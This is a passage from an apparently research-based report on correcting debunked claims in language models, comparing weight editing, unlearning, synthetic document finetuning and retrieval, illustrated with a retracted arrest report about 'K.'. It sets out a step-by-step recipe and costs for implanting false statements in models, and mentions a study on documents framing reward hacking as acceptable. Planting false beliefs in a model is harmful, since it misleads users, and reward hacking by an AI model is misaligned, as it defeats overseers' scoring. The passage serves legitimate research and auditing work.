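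Both stages were necessary. On CounterFact, the first stage alone raised Llama 3's score only from 0.6% to 3.3%. Reinforcement learning without an edit raised the ZsRE score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Adding the second stage to AlphaEdit raised its ZsRE score from 18.7% to 50.4%, but it could not repair Qwen2.5 after AlphaEdit's edits had ruined it on QAEdit. Without the part of the reward for consistency, the model often gave the right answer and then immediately went back to the old one. If that happened with K., a user would read both that the arrest never took place and that it did.

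EtCon's benchmarks all test replacing one answer with another, so its scores don't show whether it can teach a model to deny a claim. In principle it could, because its second stage scores complete answers and a developer could reward "Police never arrested K." Editing this way is much like ordinary further training, which Slocum and colleagues compared directly with editing.

Another possible solution is to use a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text, so its representation of a name can depend on the words after it as well as those before. Guo and colleagues found that the first attention layer of such a model brings the wording of the relation into the name's position, so "K. was arrested for" and "K. was not arrested for" should produce different keys. Their editor, Multi-View Edit, fits a single value to many partly hidden versions of a statement. It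 can also install the fact in the opposite direction, which raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B.

The editor did less well in free-form answers. On reworded versions of 2,272 QAEdit questions that the models had answered wrongly before editing, the edited LLaDA-8B was at least partly right on 25.5% and the edited Dream-7B on 39.3%. The method may also lose some of its advantage with denials. To make edits work for different wordings, it hides 40% or 70% of the relation's words in some versions of the statement, and "not" could be one of the hidden words.

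### Facts that follow from the edit

A successful correction should also change the model's answers about anything that depends on the claim. A model that no longer says K. was arrested should not say K. has a criminal record. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes two datasets that test this for replaced facts. MQuAKE contains questions that require several steps. For example, after an edit that makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, the model should also give a new answer about the prime minister's spouse. RippleEdits also tests other consequences, and checks whether the model has forgotten things it could recall before.

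Pohl and colleagues edited GPT-J with 16 facts at a time. On the MQuAKE benchmark, the model's written answers contained the expected answer 5.0% of the time before editing and 15.3% after editing with MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. Putting the new facts in the prompt instead raised the score to 19.8%. On RippleEdits, MEMIT lowered the score from 54.3% to 47.5%. But when the researchers checked whether each token of the expected answer was the model's top choice, MEMIT raised the RippleEdits score from 35.3% to 50.2%.

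Searching written answers for an expected word can also give false credit. For one prompt about where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, the model wrote about the Italian parliament and later added that he was born in Rome. The program counted this as correct because the text contained the expected word, "Rome".

EtCon did better than the older editors on MQuAKE, but it was still much less successful on questions that required reasoning from the new fact than on direct questions about it. After editing, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 54.1% of direct questions, 24.2% of two-step questions and 33.3% of four-step questions. Before editing, it had answered 69.1% of the two-step questions and 85.4% of the four-step ones correctly from the original facts.

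K.'s case could be harder than these tests, because a retraction removes a cause without supplying a new one. The model may also have learned some of the claim's consequences separately. If a user asks which port official the police arrested, without naming K., an edit at K.'s name might have little effect on the answer.

### Many edits to one model

Developers who audit a model will usually find more than one claim to fix. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers made up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence. With both ROME and MEMIT, the edits increasingly affected other facts, until the model suddenly collapsed. The gradual decline lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME, and a single bad edit was less likely to disable the model.

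AlphaEdit raises the limit on the number of edits but doesn't remove it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and confirmed the main scores after 2,000 edits. They could not reproduce one score, which measures how well the model's longer texts fit the new fact. For Llama 3, they got 3.4 where Fang's team had reported 32.4, and they could not find the reason. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance stayed stable up to about 3,000 and declined after about 5,000.

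The method was also less consistent on newer models, some of which have layers arranged in ways that its code was not written to handle. With Llama 3.2 1B, 91.7% of 2,000 edits succeeded, but the score on similar subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. All the editing experiments described here used models with 1 to 20 billion weights, so the limits could be different for larger models.

In the earlier audit example, a model that asserted 8% of the sampled claims probably asserted between 2,700 and 5,800 of the 50,000 in the archives. Correcting them all would use most or all of the edits that AlphaEdit could make safely, leaving little room for later retractions. An audit of debunked claims might also miss damage caused by the edits. Suresh and Hariharan found that large numbers of edits weakened both the models' general abilities and their refusal behavior on a safety test, so a developer would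 need to retest both after each large batch of corrections.

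## Can further training remove or overwrite a claim?

Developers can also remove or correct a debunked claim by training the finished model a little more, without choosing in advance which weights to change. In unlearning, this training makes the model less likely to repeat the claim but doesn't teach it a replacement, while overwriting teaches it the correct account.

The difference between forgetting a claim and learning its correction matters when the user has already seen the claim. Suppose a user pastes in one of the 400 old pages about K. and asks for a summary. A model that has forgotten the claim knows nothing that contradicts the page, so it will probably summarize the arrest as fact. If the model has learned the correct account, it can add that the news site retracted its report on day 9. Forgetting may be enough for private information that a model should never repeat, but a debunked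 claim usually needs a correction as well.

### How unlearning lowers a claim's probability

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights to minimize the sum of a forget term and a retain term:

average of log p(a | q) over the forget questions + λ × average of −log p(a | q) over the retain questions.

Here p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. The forget questions are about the claim, the retain questions are about things the model should keep, and λ sets the balance between the forget and retain terms. The retain term is the ordinary training penalty. The forget term is the same penalty with its sign reversed, so training makes the learned answer less likely.

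Gradient difference applies this formula directly. Each step changes the weights to lower the penalty on the retain questions and raise it on the forget questions. The weakness is that log p has no minimum, so the forget term never stops pushing p down. In the simplified calculation for K., where p is the probability of the arrest, the force of this push is 1 − p. It is 0.09 when p is 0.91, and 0.99 when p has dropped to 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest when the claim is almost gone, and it can damage other knowledge that depends on the same weights.

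Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the push by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself from before unlearning. Its loss for each forget question is

−(2/β) log σ(β log(p₀/p)),

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the answer, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The slope of this loss equals the slope of the plain forget term multiplied by 2/(1 + (p₀/p)^β). The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as p falls. With β at 0.3, it is about 0.22 by the time p has dropped to a thousandth of p₀. Developers often add a retain term to NPO too, because the frozen copy does nothing to protect other answers.

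### Unlearning claims from retracted papers

Paul and colleagues ran the most direct test of these methods on debunked claims. Their benchmark, SciUnlearn, draws on papers in Dolma, a public training collection, and includes 91 papers that journals later retracted. GPT-5 extracted 141 claims from these papers and wrote up to eight questions about each, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and assertion and reason (which asks whether one statement explains another). The researchers kept only the questions that the open model OLMo-3-7B could already answer and divided them into two groups covering the same claims. They then made the model unlearn one group and tested it on both, because removing a claim should lower scores on both groups.

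The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the retracted paper. The cited papers supplied the sound claims that the models were supposed to keep. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and method | Trained questions | Other questions, same claims | Claims from cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 87.94 | 84.61 | 87.33 | 58.75 |
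| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.61 | 78.46 | 86.31 | 58.90 |
| OLMo, NPO with retain set | 62.82 | 75.12 | 68.77 | 55.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.61 | 76.15 | 83.71 | 64.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 67.94 | 75.38 | 84.95 | 64.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with retain set | 33.07 | 12.82 | 66.17 | 51.05 |

Gradient difference halved OLMo's score on the questions it had trained on but lowered its score on the others by only six points. The gap was wider for true-or-false questions in the benchmark's computer science set. After unlearning, the model got 68 of the 101 trained questions wrong and none of the 101 others, so it had learned to avoid certain answers to certain sentences.

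Llama with NPO is the exception, since its score fell even further on the questions it had not trained on. But the model also lost about a third of its above-chance MMLU score and much of what it had learned from the cited papers. Forgetting alone would not explain a score as low as 12.82%, because a model that had simply lost the claims would still guess half of the true-or-false questions and a quarter of the multiple-choice ones correctly. Training Llama on the other group instead lowered its score on that group to 1.79%. Either the model was picking wrong answers systematically, which requires some trace of the right ones, or it had stopped giving usable answers.

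Systematic reversal would be dangerous in K.'s case. A model that has learned the false report answers "true" to "Police arrested K. for fraud" and "false" to "Police arrested K. for theft." If a developer puts both questions in the forget group, unlearning makes both answers less likely. The model then denies the fraud arrest, which looks like a correction, and may affirm an arrest for theft that nobody reported.

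Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly limited to the trained questions, but one of their results is less clear. When OLMo unlearned the second group by gradient difference, exact answers to the first group also fell, from 87.94% to 54.87%. Answers about the cited papers fell from 87.33% to 68.32%, so the training affected more than the retracted claims. A looser score, based on shared wording, dropped much less on the first group, from 94.65% to 82.51%. That could happen if many answers to the assertion-and-reason questions became only partly wrong. The recommended settings also differed, with 50 passes over the data for one group and 10 for the other, so it is hard to compare the effects of unlearning each group.

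There is little evidence about answers in the model's own words. On 50 open questions about the computer science claims, gradient difference raised OLMo's average penalty for the original answer from 1.39 to 2.59. The original answer became less likely, but the test did not check what the model would write instead.

Widely cited claims seem to be the hardest to remove. The researchers compared papers whose claims the model got wrong only in the trained group with papers whose claims it got wrong in both groups. The second set had fewer citations in most comparisons. This may be because a well-known claim also appears in many other texts, each of which separately affects the weights. K.'s 400 pages would have a similar but smaller effect.

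### Rumors that come back

Unlearned claims can also return when the model trains again. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tested this with transfer rumors about 80 Premier League footballers. The researchers trained two Qwen vision-language models on the rumors and on accurate facts about the players. They then used five methods to make the models unlearn the rumors, and trained them again on the corrected facts. The rumors were easy to recover through this further training, and prompts designed to draw them out worked against every method.

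The results also depended heavily on how the researchers questioned the model. One unlearning method, which tries to keep the model's other predictions close to those of the original, nearly stopped the larger model from writing the rumors, reducing the score for matching a rumor from 0.974 to 0.032. Yet on multiple-choice questions the model picked the rumor 65.0% of the time, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. These rumors were recent additions to the models, so the experiment can't show how well unlearning would work on claims from pretraining, but older and more widely repeated claims are unlikely to be easier to remove.

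In one experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, leaving a falsehood out of later training did not remove it. Models that had learned false capitals were trained for another 2,048 steps on text that did not mention the countries, and the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals suppressed the false ones but did not always correct the models' choices in the card game.

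### Synthetic document finetuning

The most thoroughly tested way to overwrite a claim is synthetic document finetuning, which imitates the way a model learned the claim in the first place. Slocum and colleagues use these steps:

1. Write a background account of several paragraphs that describes a world in which the chosen statement is true, with supporting detail and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the statement (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then specific ideas for each type, then write the documents in full.
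3. Have a model criticize and revise each document so that it agrees with the background account and states the main point clearly.
4. Put a short marker at the start of each document, and leave the marker out of the penalty calculation.
5. Mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.
6. Train the model on the mixture by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. The researchers train only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), which is cheaper than changing all of them.

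Writing the usual 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, cost about $80 per statement with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

Keeping the documents consistent with the background account and stating the main point plainly both helped considerably, while making the documents more realistic did little. Varying the documents had no clear effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. A model trained on 40,000 rewordings of the background account could therefore pass a simple audit of direct questions and still rely on the old claim elsewhere.

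### How deeply the new account takes hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared the method with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions for each statement and used the most effective one. AlphaEdit accepts only short factual statements, so they split each background account into single sentences.

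To test generality, researchers gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both influenced the answers, except for the most absurd claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often installed one detail of a story without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help.

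Prompting held up much worse than training on documents when models were challenged. In one test, an instruction told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, Claude argued against the statement for four turns. Prompted models often gave way, while models trained on documents usually held their position and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Reasoning at length also made little difference, with Qwen3-32B switching sides in at most 10% of cases. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested 25 models, with only 10,000 documents for each, and also found that statements from synthetic documents withstood repeated objections better than statements supplied in a prompt.

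The last tests examined the models' internal activity. A probe trained to distinguish true from false general-knowledge statements usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true statements together in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes found most of them, but missed every invented event dated after the model's cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

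These results may overstate how consistently the models used the new statements. Claude judged the answers, and the researchers left out those that did not clearly favor either version. This would have excluded expressions of doubt, which an audit needs to record.

The new account may also be shallower than these tests suggest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may rely on the statement only in some contexts. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) as compatible with good behavior. They hoped this would stop later training on reward hacking from causing misbehavior elsewhere, but it did not. Teaching an attitude toward a behavior is quite different from teaching that an event never happened,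 but the result is a reason to repeat an audit after any further training.

### From implanting falsehoods to correcting them

All 24 statements were false, so it is an inference that the method would also work for corrections. The closest match to K.'s case is the group of invented events set before the cutoff. In one, Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf, which he had in fact joined. The model's training text contained the real event, and the new documents had to make the model treat it as not having happened. Teaching a model that police never arrested K. would require the same kind of change. Training implanted the statements in this group well, usually with 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

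A correction may even be easier, because it agrees with any accurate text the model has already learned. K. is also far less famous than Johnson, so there is less to overwrite. But a user who asks about Johnson probably wants to know which tour he joined, and the documents answer that question. K.'s documents mostly contain a denial, and each one repeats the accusation.

If the developer's account of K. contains an error, this method will teach the model the error as thoroughly as the facts. One implanted statement was that traders unconsciously favor prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence, and its background account credited the discovery to an invented Dr. Elena Marconi. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to improve a trading program, it cited her research. Documents about K. therefore must not contain invented colleagues, motives or quotations, even if these would look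 natural in a news article.

### When other knowledge depends on the old claim

Overwriting a claim becomes harder when the model has learned many other things that fit it. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, discuss a test edit that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. Thousands of Wikipedia pages mention the UK and Europe together, and a model that learns the edit still has what it learned about British teams in European football. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on edits like this one, where the old pair of names appeared together on many pages. The finetuned model answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly.

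In that example, the surrounding knowledge was true and the edit was false. A debunked claim reverses this, but it could create a similar conflict if enough text builds on it. A retracted paper with hundreds of citations leaves behind reviews, follow-up studies and perhaps treatment advice, none of which disappears when the model learns about the retraction. A developer should include those consequences in the documents. K.'s arrest has fewer consequences, such as a supposed criminal record and a reason for tighter accounting rules at the port.

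Zheng and colleagues avoided such conflicts in their own benchmark by inventing plausible events for 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons, elections and a football World Cup. Their training method, SYNAPSE, combines synthetic news articles with pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The rejected answers are outdated, invented or needlessly evasive. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the basic loss is

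−log σ(β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l))).

Without the term containing w, this loss is the NPO loss up to a constant factor. Adding a preferred answer lets the developer replace a claim instead of only removing it. In K.'s case, the developer can mark "No, the news site retracted that report" as preferred and both "Police arrested K." and "I have no information about K." as rejected.

After learning 542 invented facts through SYNAPSE, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.67% of the questions about them correctly, compared with at most 63.32% when the facts were put in the prompt instead. Prompting worked better for simple questions, especially those about exact numbers, while SYNAPSE worked better for questions about the facts' consequences. SYNAPSE has not been tested on retractions, and its results for new events may not carry over to claims that a model has already learned.

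Another of the team's experiments did change existing facts. They made 100 false edits and trained Llama to prefer the new version in pairs of answers. The model then gave the expected answer to 76% of new questions affected by the edits. But on questions about the same or similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it scored 10.04%, compared with 54.13% without this training. When the team added pairs that trained the model to prefer the true answer on unedited subjects, that score rose to 52.07%, and the model still gave the expected answer to 77% of the new questions affected by the edits. A correction for K. would need similar examples, or the model may learn to deny every accusation against a port official.

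### A document set for K.

| Part of the set | What it would contain for K. | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Checked background account | The report on day 0, the retraction on day 9, and the fact that police never arrested K. | Keeps every document consistent |
| Varied documents | News items about the retraction, a staff profile, a journalism lesson, a timeline, questions and answers | Helps the correction reach indirect questions |
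| Ordinary web pages | As many unrelated pages as there are documents about K. | Keeps the model from bringing up K. elsewhere |
| Answer pairs | The retraction preferred to the arrest, to a refusal and to invented details | Teaches the model to correct the claim instead of avoiding it |
| Contrast cases | An official whom a court did convict, an official nobody has accused, and one who does not exist | Preserves true accusations and honest "I don't know" answers |

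Some of the documents should describe K.'s work without mentioning the arrest, so that K.'s name doesn't always appear next to the accusation. Others should start from the consequences, for example by explaining the real reason for the port's new accounting rules, if the developer has a source for it. This advice combines findings from several experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole on a real retraction.

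At Claude Haiku's price, 2,000 to 10,000 documents for each claim would cost $4 to $20. The total for the 24 claims that the example audit found would be less than $500, though the staff time to check the accounts against sources would cost much more. Slocum and colleagues implanted 40 statements at once in the small Llama model, so 24 claims is within the range they tried. Correcting thousands of claims in one model this way would go far beyond that range.

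### Side effects to test

A model trained on many documents about one subject tends to bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false story about the approval of a drug called Relyvrio, and it mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The ordinary web pages and the uncounted marker reduced this problem considerably but did not eliminate it. The problem would be especially harmful for K., because a model that mentions the retraction unprompted also exposes people to an accusation they had never heard. The developer should ask the model about ports, fraud and careers in shipping, and count how often it mentions K.

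Further training can also weaken a model's general abilities, so these need checking. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, training Llama on event data alone lowered its score from 32.97% to 26.76% on a set of factual questions, and from 22.79% to 13.95% on a test of following instructions. Mixing in general examples of good answers raised the scores to 31.14% and 24.83%.

To find out what causes such losses, the developer needs to train a second model for just as long on other accurate text. When Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals, its MMLU score fell by 4.39 points. A matching model trained on true capitals lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference could be due to chance. Almost all of the loss came from the extra training itself, so correcting a model with accurate documents could lower its score just as much.

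The developer should also check that the model can still change its answer. It is useful for the model to hold firm when a user insists that police arrested K., but not when a court has since convicted K. of something else and the user pastes in the verdict. A good test would give the repaired model an old copy of the false report and a realistic new court ruling, and check that it rejects the report and takes account of the ruling.

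## Does looking up sources stop a model repeating the claim?

With retrieval grounding, a retraction can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, because the system puts the text it finds into the prompt. This prevents many errors. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots with web access debunked recent false stories about three quarters of the time. But in K.'s case, the false report could prevail at any of the several steps in the process.

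### From a question about K. to an answer

Suppose a chatbot uses the model whose training data ended on day 8, and a user asks on day 60 whether police arrested K. Some products search for every question, while others let the model choose whether to search. A model that searches only when its confidence is low may skip the search, because it learned the report from many pages. Elbadry and colleagues found similar misplaced confidence with outdated facts. A search is even less likely when K. is not the main subject, such as when a user asks the chatbot to rank K. and four other candidates for treasurer.

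If the system does search, it has to turn the question into search terms. "K. arrested fraud" closely matches the false report. "K. arrest retraction" would work better, but nothing in the user's question or the model's weights would lead it to add "retraction". The search language matters too. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about an AI tool that found and summarized the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. An English-only search would have missed it.

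The search engine then ranks what it finds. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, used a common method that cuts documents into passages of 500 characters and converts the question and each passage into lists of 512 numbers representing their meaning. It then selects the 12 passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. This measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether it is true. Since 500 characters is only about 80 words, a correction notice at the top of a long article and the accusation it corrects further down will usually end up in different passages, and the system may retrieve only the accusation.

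The model next has to weigh the passages against one another and against what it learned in training. Even if it takes the correction into account, it may not mention it until well into the answer. In its test, NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

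An answer can also cite a good source and add a claim that isn't in it. According to NPR, research from Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. An answer about K. could therefore link to the retraction and still mention the arrest.

### How ranking changes the odds

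If the system picks five pages at random from the 400 false ones and the 40 retractions, the probability that all five are false is

(400/440) × (399/439) × (398/438) × (397/437) × (396/436) ≈ 0.62.

About 62% of draws therefore contain no correction. Another 31% contain exactly one, and the model would have to follow it over four pages that contradict it. Corrections outnumber false pages in only 0.6% of draws. The share of draws with no correction falls to 38% with ten pages and 14% with twenty, but there are still ten false pages for every correction on average.

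Real search engines don't draw at random, and the ranking rule can change these odds completely.

| How the system picks five pages | Chance of no correction |
|---|---|
| At random | 62% |
| Each retraction is ten times as likely to be picked as a false page | 3% |
| Newest first, and nobody repeats the claim after the retractions | 0% |
| Newest first, and five new articles repeat the claim on day 30 | 100% |
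| At random, but the original report brings its retraction with it | 61% |
| At random, but 100 of the 400 false pages bring the retraction with them | 15% |

Ranking sources by date works until writers repeat the old story in new articles. It can also fail when a website puts a new date on an old page.

Ranking pages by their source's reputation would push down anonymous copies and rumors. But the same news site published both the accusation and the retraction, so its reputation supports both pages equally.

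A link to a correction notice is more dependable, because the system can follow it however many pages repeat the claim. But linking only the original report lowers the chance of missing the correction by just one percentage point, because the other 399 pages still have no link. Someone would also have to match the copies and retellings to the retraction, which is much harder than marking one journal paper as retracted.

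Developers can also restrict the search to a collection that people have already checked. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarizes a study by DeVerna and colleagues that tested models on PolitiFact ratings. Reasoning improved the models' scores only slightly, and built-in web search did not make them reliable. Giving them curated evidence helped more. Curated evidence would work for a famous false claim, but a collection of fact-checks may contain nothing about K.

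### When retrieved text contradicts the weights

Retrieval grounding also depends on the model using the retrieved text over what it learned in training. Özer and Yıldız describe earlier research in which models followed outside text when it was coherent and unambiguous. When the prompt contained evidence for both sides, the models, especially the larger ones, tended to rely on what they had learned in training. A prompt with four false pages and one retraction could therefore lead K.'s model to rely on the false report it had learned.

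In their own experiment, Özer and Yıldız asked models questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and gave them versions of Wikipedia pages from different years. They split the questions into those each model had answered correctly from memory and those it had answered wrongly. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly when given the documents. It had answered 62% of the questions correctly from memory, and the last column uses that figure to combine the two groups.

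| What the model received | Previously right | Previously wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page, version closest to the year asked about | 83% | 65% | 76% |
| Whole page, latest version | 76% | 62% | 71% |
| Selected passages, closest version | 92% | 78% | 87% |
| Selected passages, latest version | 90% | 77% | 85% |
| Organized notes | 90% | 81% | 87% |

The documents helped overall, but supplying the whole latest page made 24% of the previously correct answers wrong. Selected passages caused fewer of these errors, probably because they left out irrelevant text. Some of the errors may be due to chance, since a model can guess correctly once and wrongly the next time. The three models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may handle conflicting text better.

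The organized notes come from a method in which the model extracts facts from the documents, stores each one as a subject, a relation, an object and a time, and answers only from the matching entries. It worked particularly well with the smaller models. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 83% of the questions it had previously got wrong, compared with 61% when it received the whole latest page. For K., however, the notes might contain "K., arrested for, fraud, day 0", and the format has no obvious place to record that this never happened. Sorting by date can resolve conflicts about LeBron James's team, because each team was right for some year, but it can't correct the report about K., which was never true.

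Where a developer's software inserts the retrieved text can also matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave six models questions they could already answer correctly, each with a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. Five of the six adopted the wrong answer more often when the paragraph appeared as a user message than as an earlier message from the model itself. Putting the paragraph in its own user message, separate from the question, also raised the rate, by 5 to 8 percentage points for most models and by an average of 22 for a Mistral model.

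Before they were trained to follow instructions, the four open models were most easily misled by text in their own earlier messages. That training apparently makes most models defer more to what users supply, which helps when a user pastes in a retraction but does harm when the user pastes in the false report. Labels can reduce the problem, as dates and correction tags did in Gracia's test.

### Retracted papers in research tools

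Retrieval should work especially well for scientific papers, because a program can check for retractions in databases such as Crossref and PubMed. Many tools evidently don't do this well. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports tests of nine free tools, which researchers at the Medical University of Graz ran between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted recently.

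For each paper, the tools were asked to give an overview of its subject, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, and state whether it had been retracted and why. A tool passed only if it answered all five questions correctly.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in subject overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
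| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are made for researchers, yet none of them gave a passing answer about any paper. The team suggests that the tools rely on fixed databases that don't keep up with retraction notices, but could not confirm this. Strict marking lowered all the scores, because the team counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. Answers were also unstable. When the team asked Consensus the same question twice, its score changed about a quarter of the time.

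The team separately analyzed OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for health professionals, because it covers only medicine and could not handle all 15 papers. It did very well on the subject overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers. A tool can keep a retracted paper out of an overview by citing other papers, without recognizing that it was retracted. A doctor who asks about the retracted paper by name may get no warning.

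Finding real documents is easier than checking whether their findings still hold. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported the answers. Retrieval may therefore remove invented references, such as those DeepSeek gave in Yao's tests, but still supply real papers with unsound findings.

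### Audits of answers about the news

The July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, used 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, all of which had first appeared since December 2025. The researchers asked a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each story. To count as a debunking, an answer had to open with the right answer or challenge the false premise, and also analyze the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion.

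The AI summaries shown above search results debunked the stories less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries debunked them most of the time, Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also counted how often the relevant links on a search engine's first page gave only the false story. Chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than those first pages did, and the summaries did so more often. This matters to people like K. because false search summaries have already led to lawsuits.

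Google objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. The objection is reasonable for estimates of how often ordinary users see false claims, but questions about K. are rare too. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which NPR describes, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. K.'s 400 pages and 40 retractions fit that description.

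Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2024 audit and 35% of the time in its August 2025 audit, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The January audit used only ten false claims about current news, so the fall may partly reflect which claims it included.

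The largest study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers a much wider range of errors. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) conducted it with the BBC and other public broadcasters from 18 countries. Journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors.

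None of these figures measures how often chatbots assert debunked claims, because the errors also include outdated facts, invented details and wrong attributions. The EBU and BBC found some improvement on an earlier BBC study, although the results are not directly comparable. The toolkit they published with their newer study also lists misattributed syndicated stories among the errors. If a chatbot makes that mistake with K.'s story, it could present many copies of one report as independent confirmation.

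### Separating errors of retrieval from errors of memory

The age of a claim helps show where an error came from. Most of the claims in NewsGuard's audits are probably too new for the tested models to have learned, so either the search supplied them or the models accepted the premise of the question. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise in these errors between 2024 and 2025 to companies giving chatbots web access and making them less likely to decline to answer. Both changes improved some answers but also let chatbots repeat claims they could not have learned in training.

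New fact checks offer another way to test whether search helps, because models trained before they were published cannot have learned them in training. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them. It lists far fewer mistakes from after publication, which suggests that the chatbots were finding the corrections through search, although answers also vary by chance.

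Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it described real footage of a 2020 market fire, which had circulated with a false caption, as AI-generated.

Fact checks can also help when a model remembers them from training. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. The models rejected the stories in 81% of the 2,268 answers, repeated them in 3% and were unclear in 16%. They rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. When the fact checks had appeared before the models' cutoffs, the models echoed their vocabulary, which suggests that they had learned the fact checks in training. The higher rejection rate doesn't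 prove that the fact checks helped, because fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to recognize as false.

A developer can distinguish between possible reasons a model repeats a particular claim by asking it the same question with search off, with search on, and with search off but the retraction pasted into the prompt.

| Search off | Search on | Retraction supplied | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
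| False | False | Correct | The search did not run or did not deliver the correction |
| False | False | False | The model does not use the correction even when it has it |
| False | Correct | Correct | The weights still hold the claim, but search makes up for it |
| Correct | False | Correct | The search brought the claim in |

Only the last pattern is purely an error of retrieval. Each version needs several attempts, for the same reason that an audit does.

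### A list of corrections in the prompt

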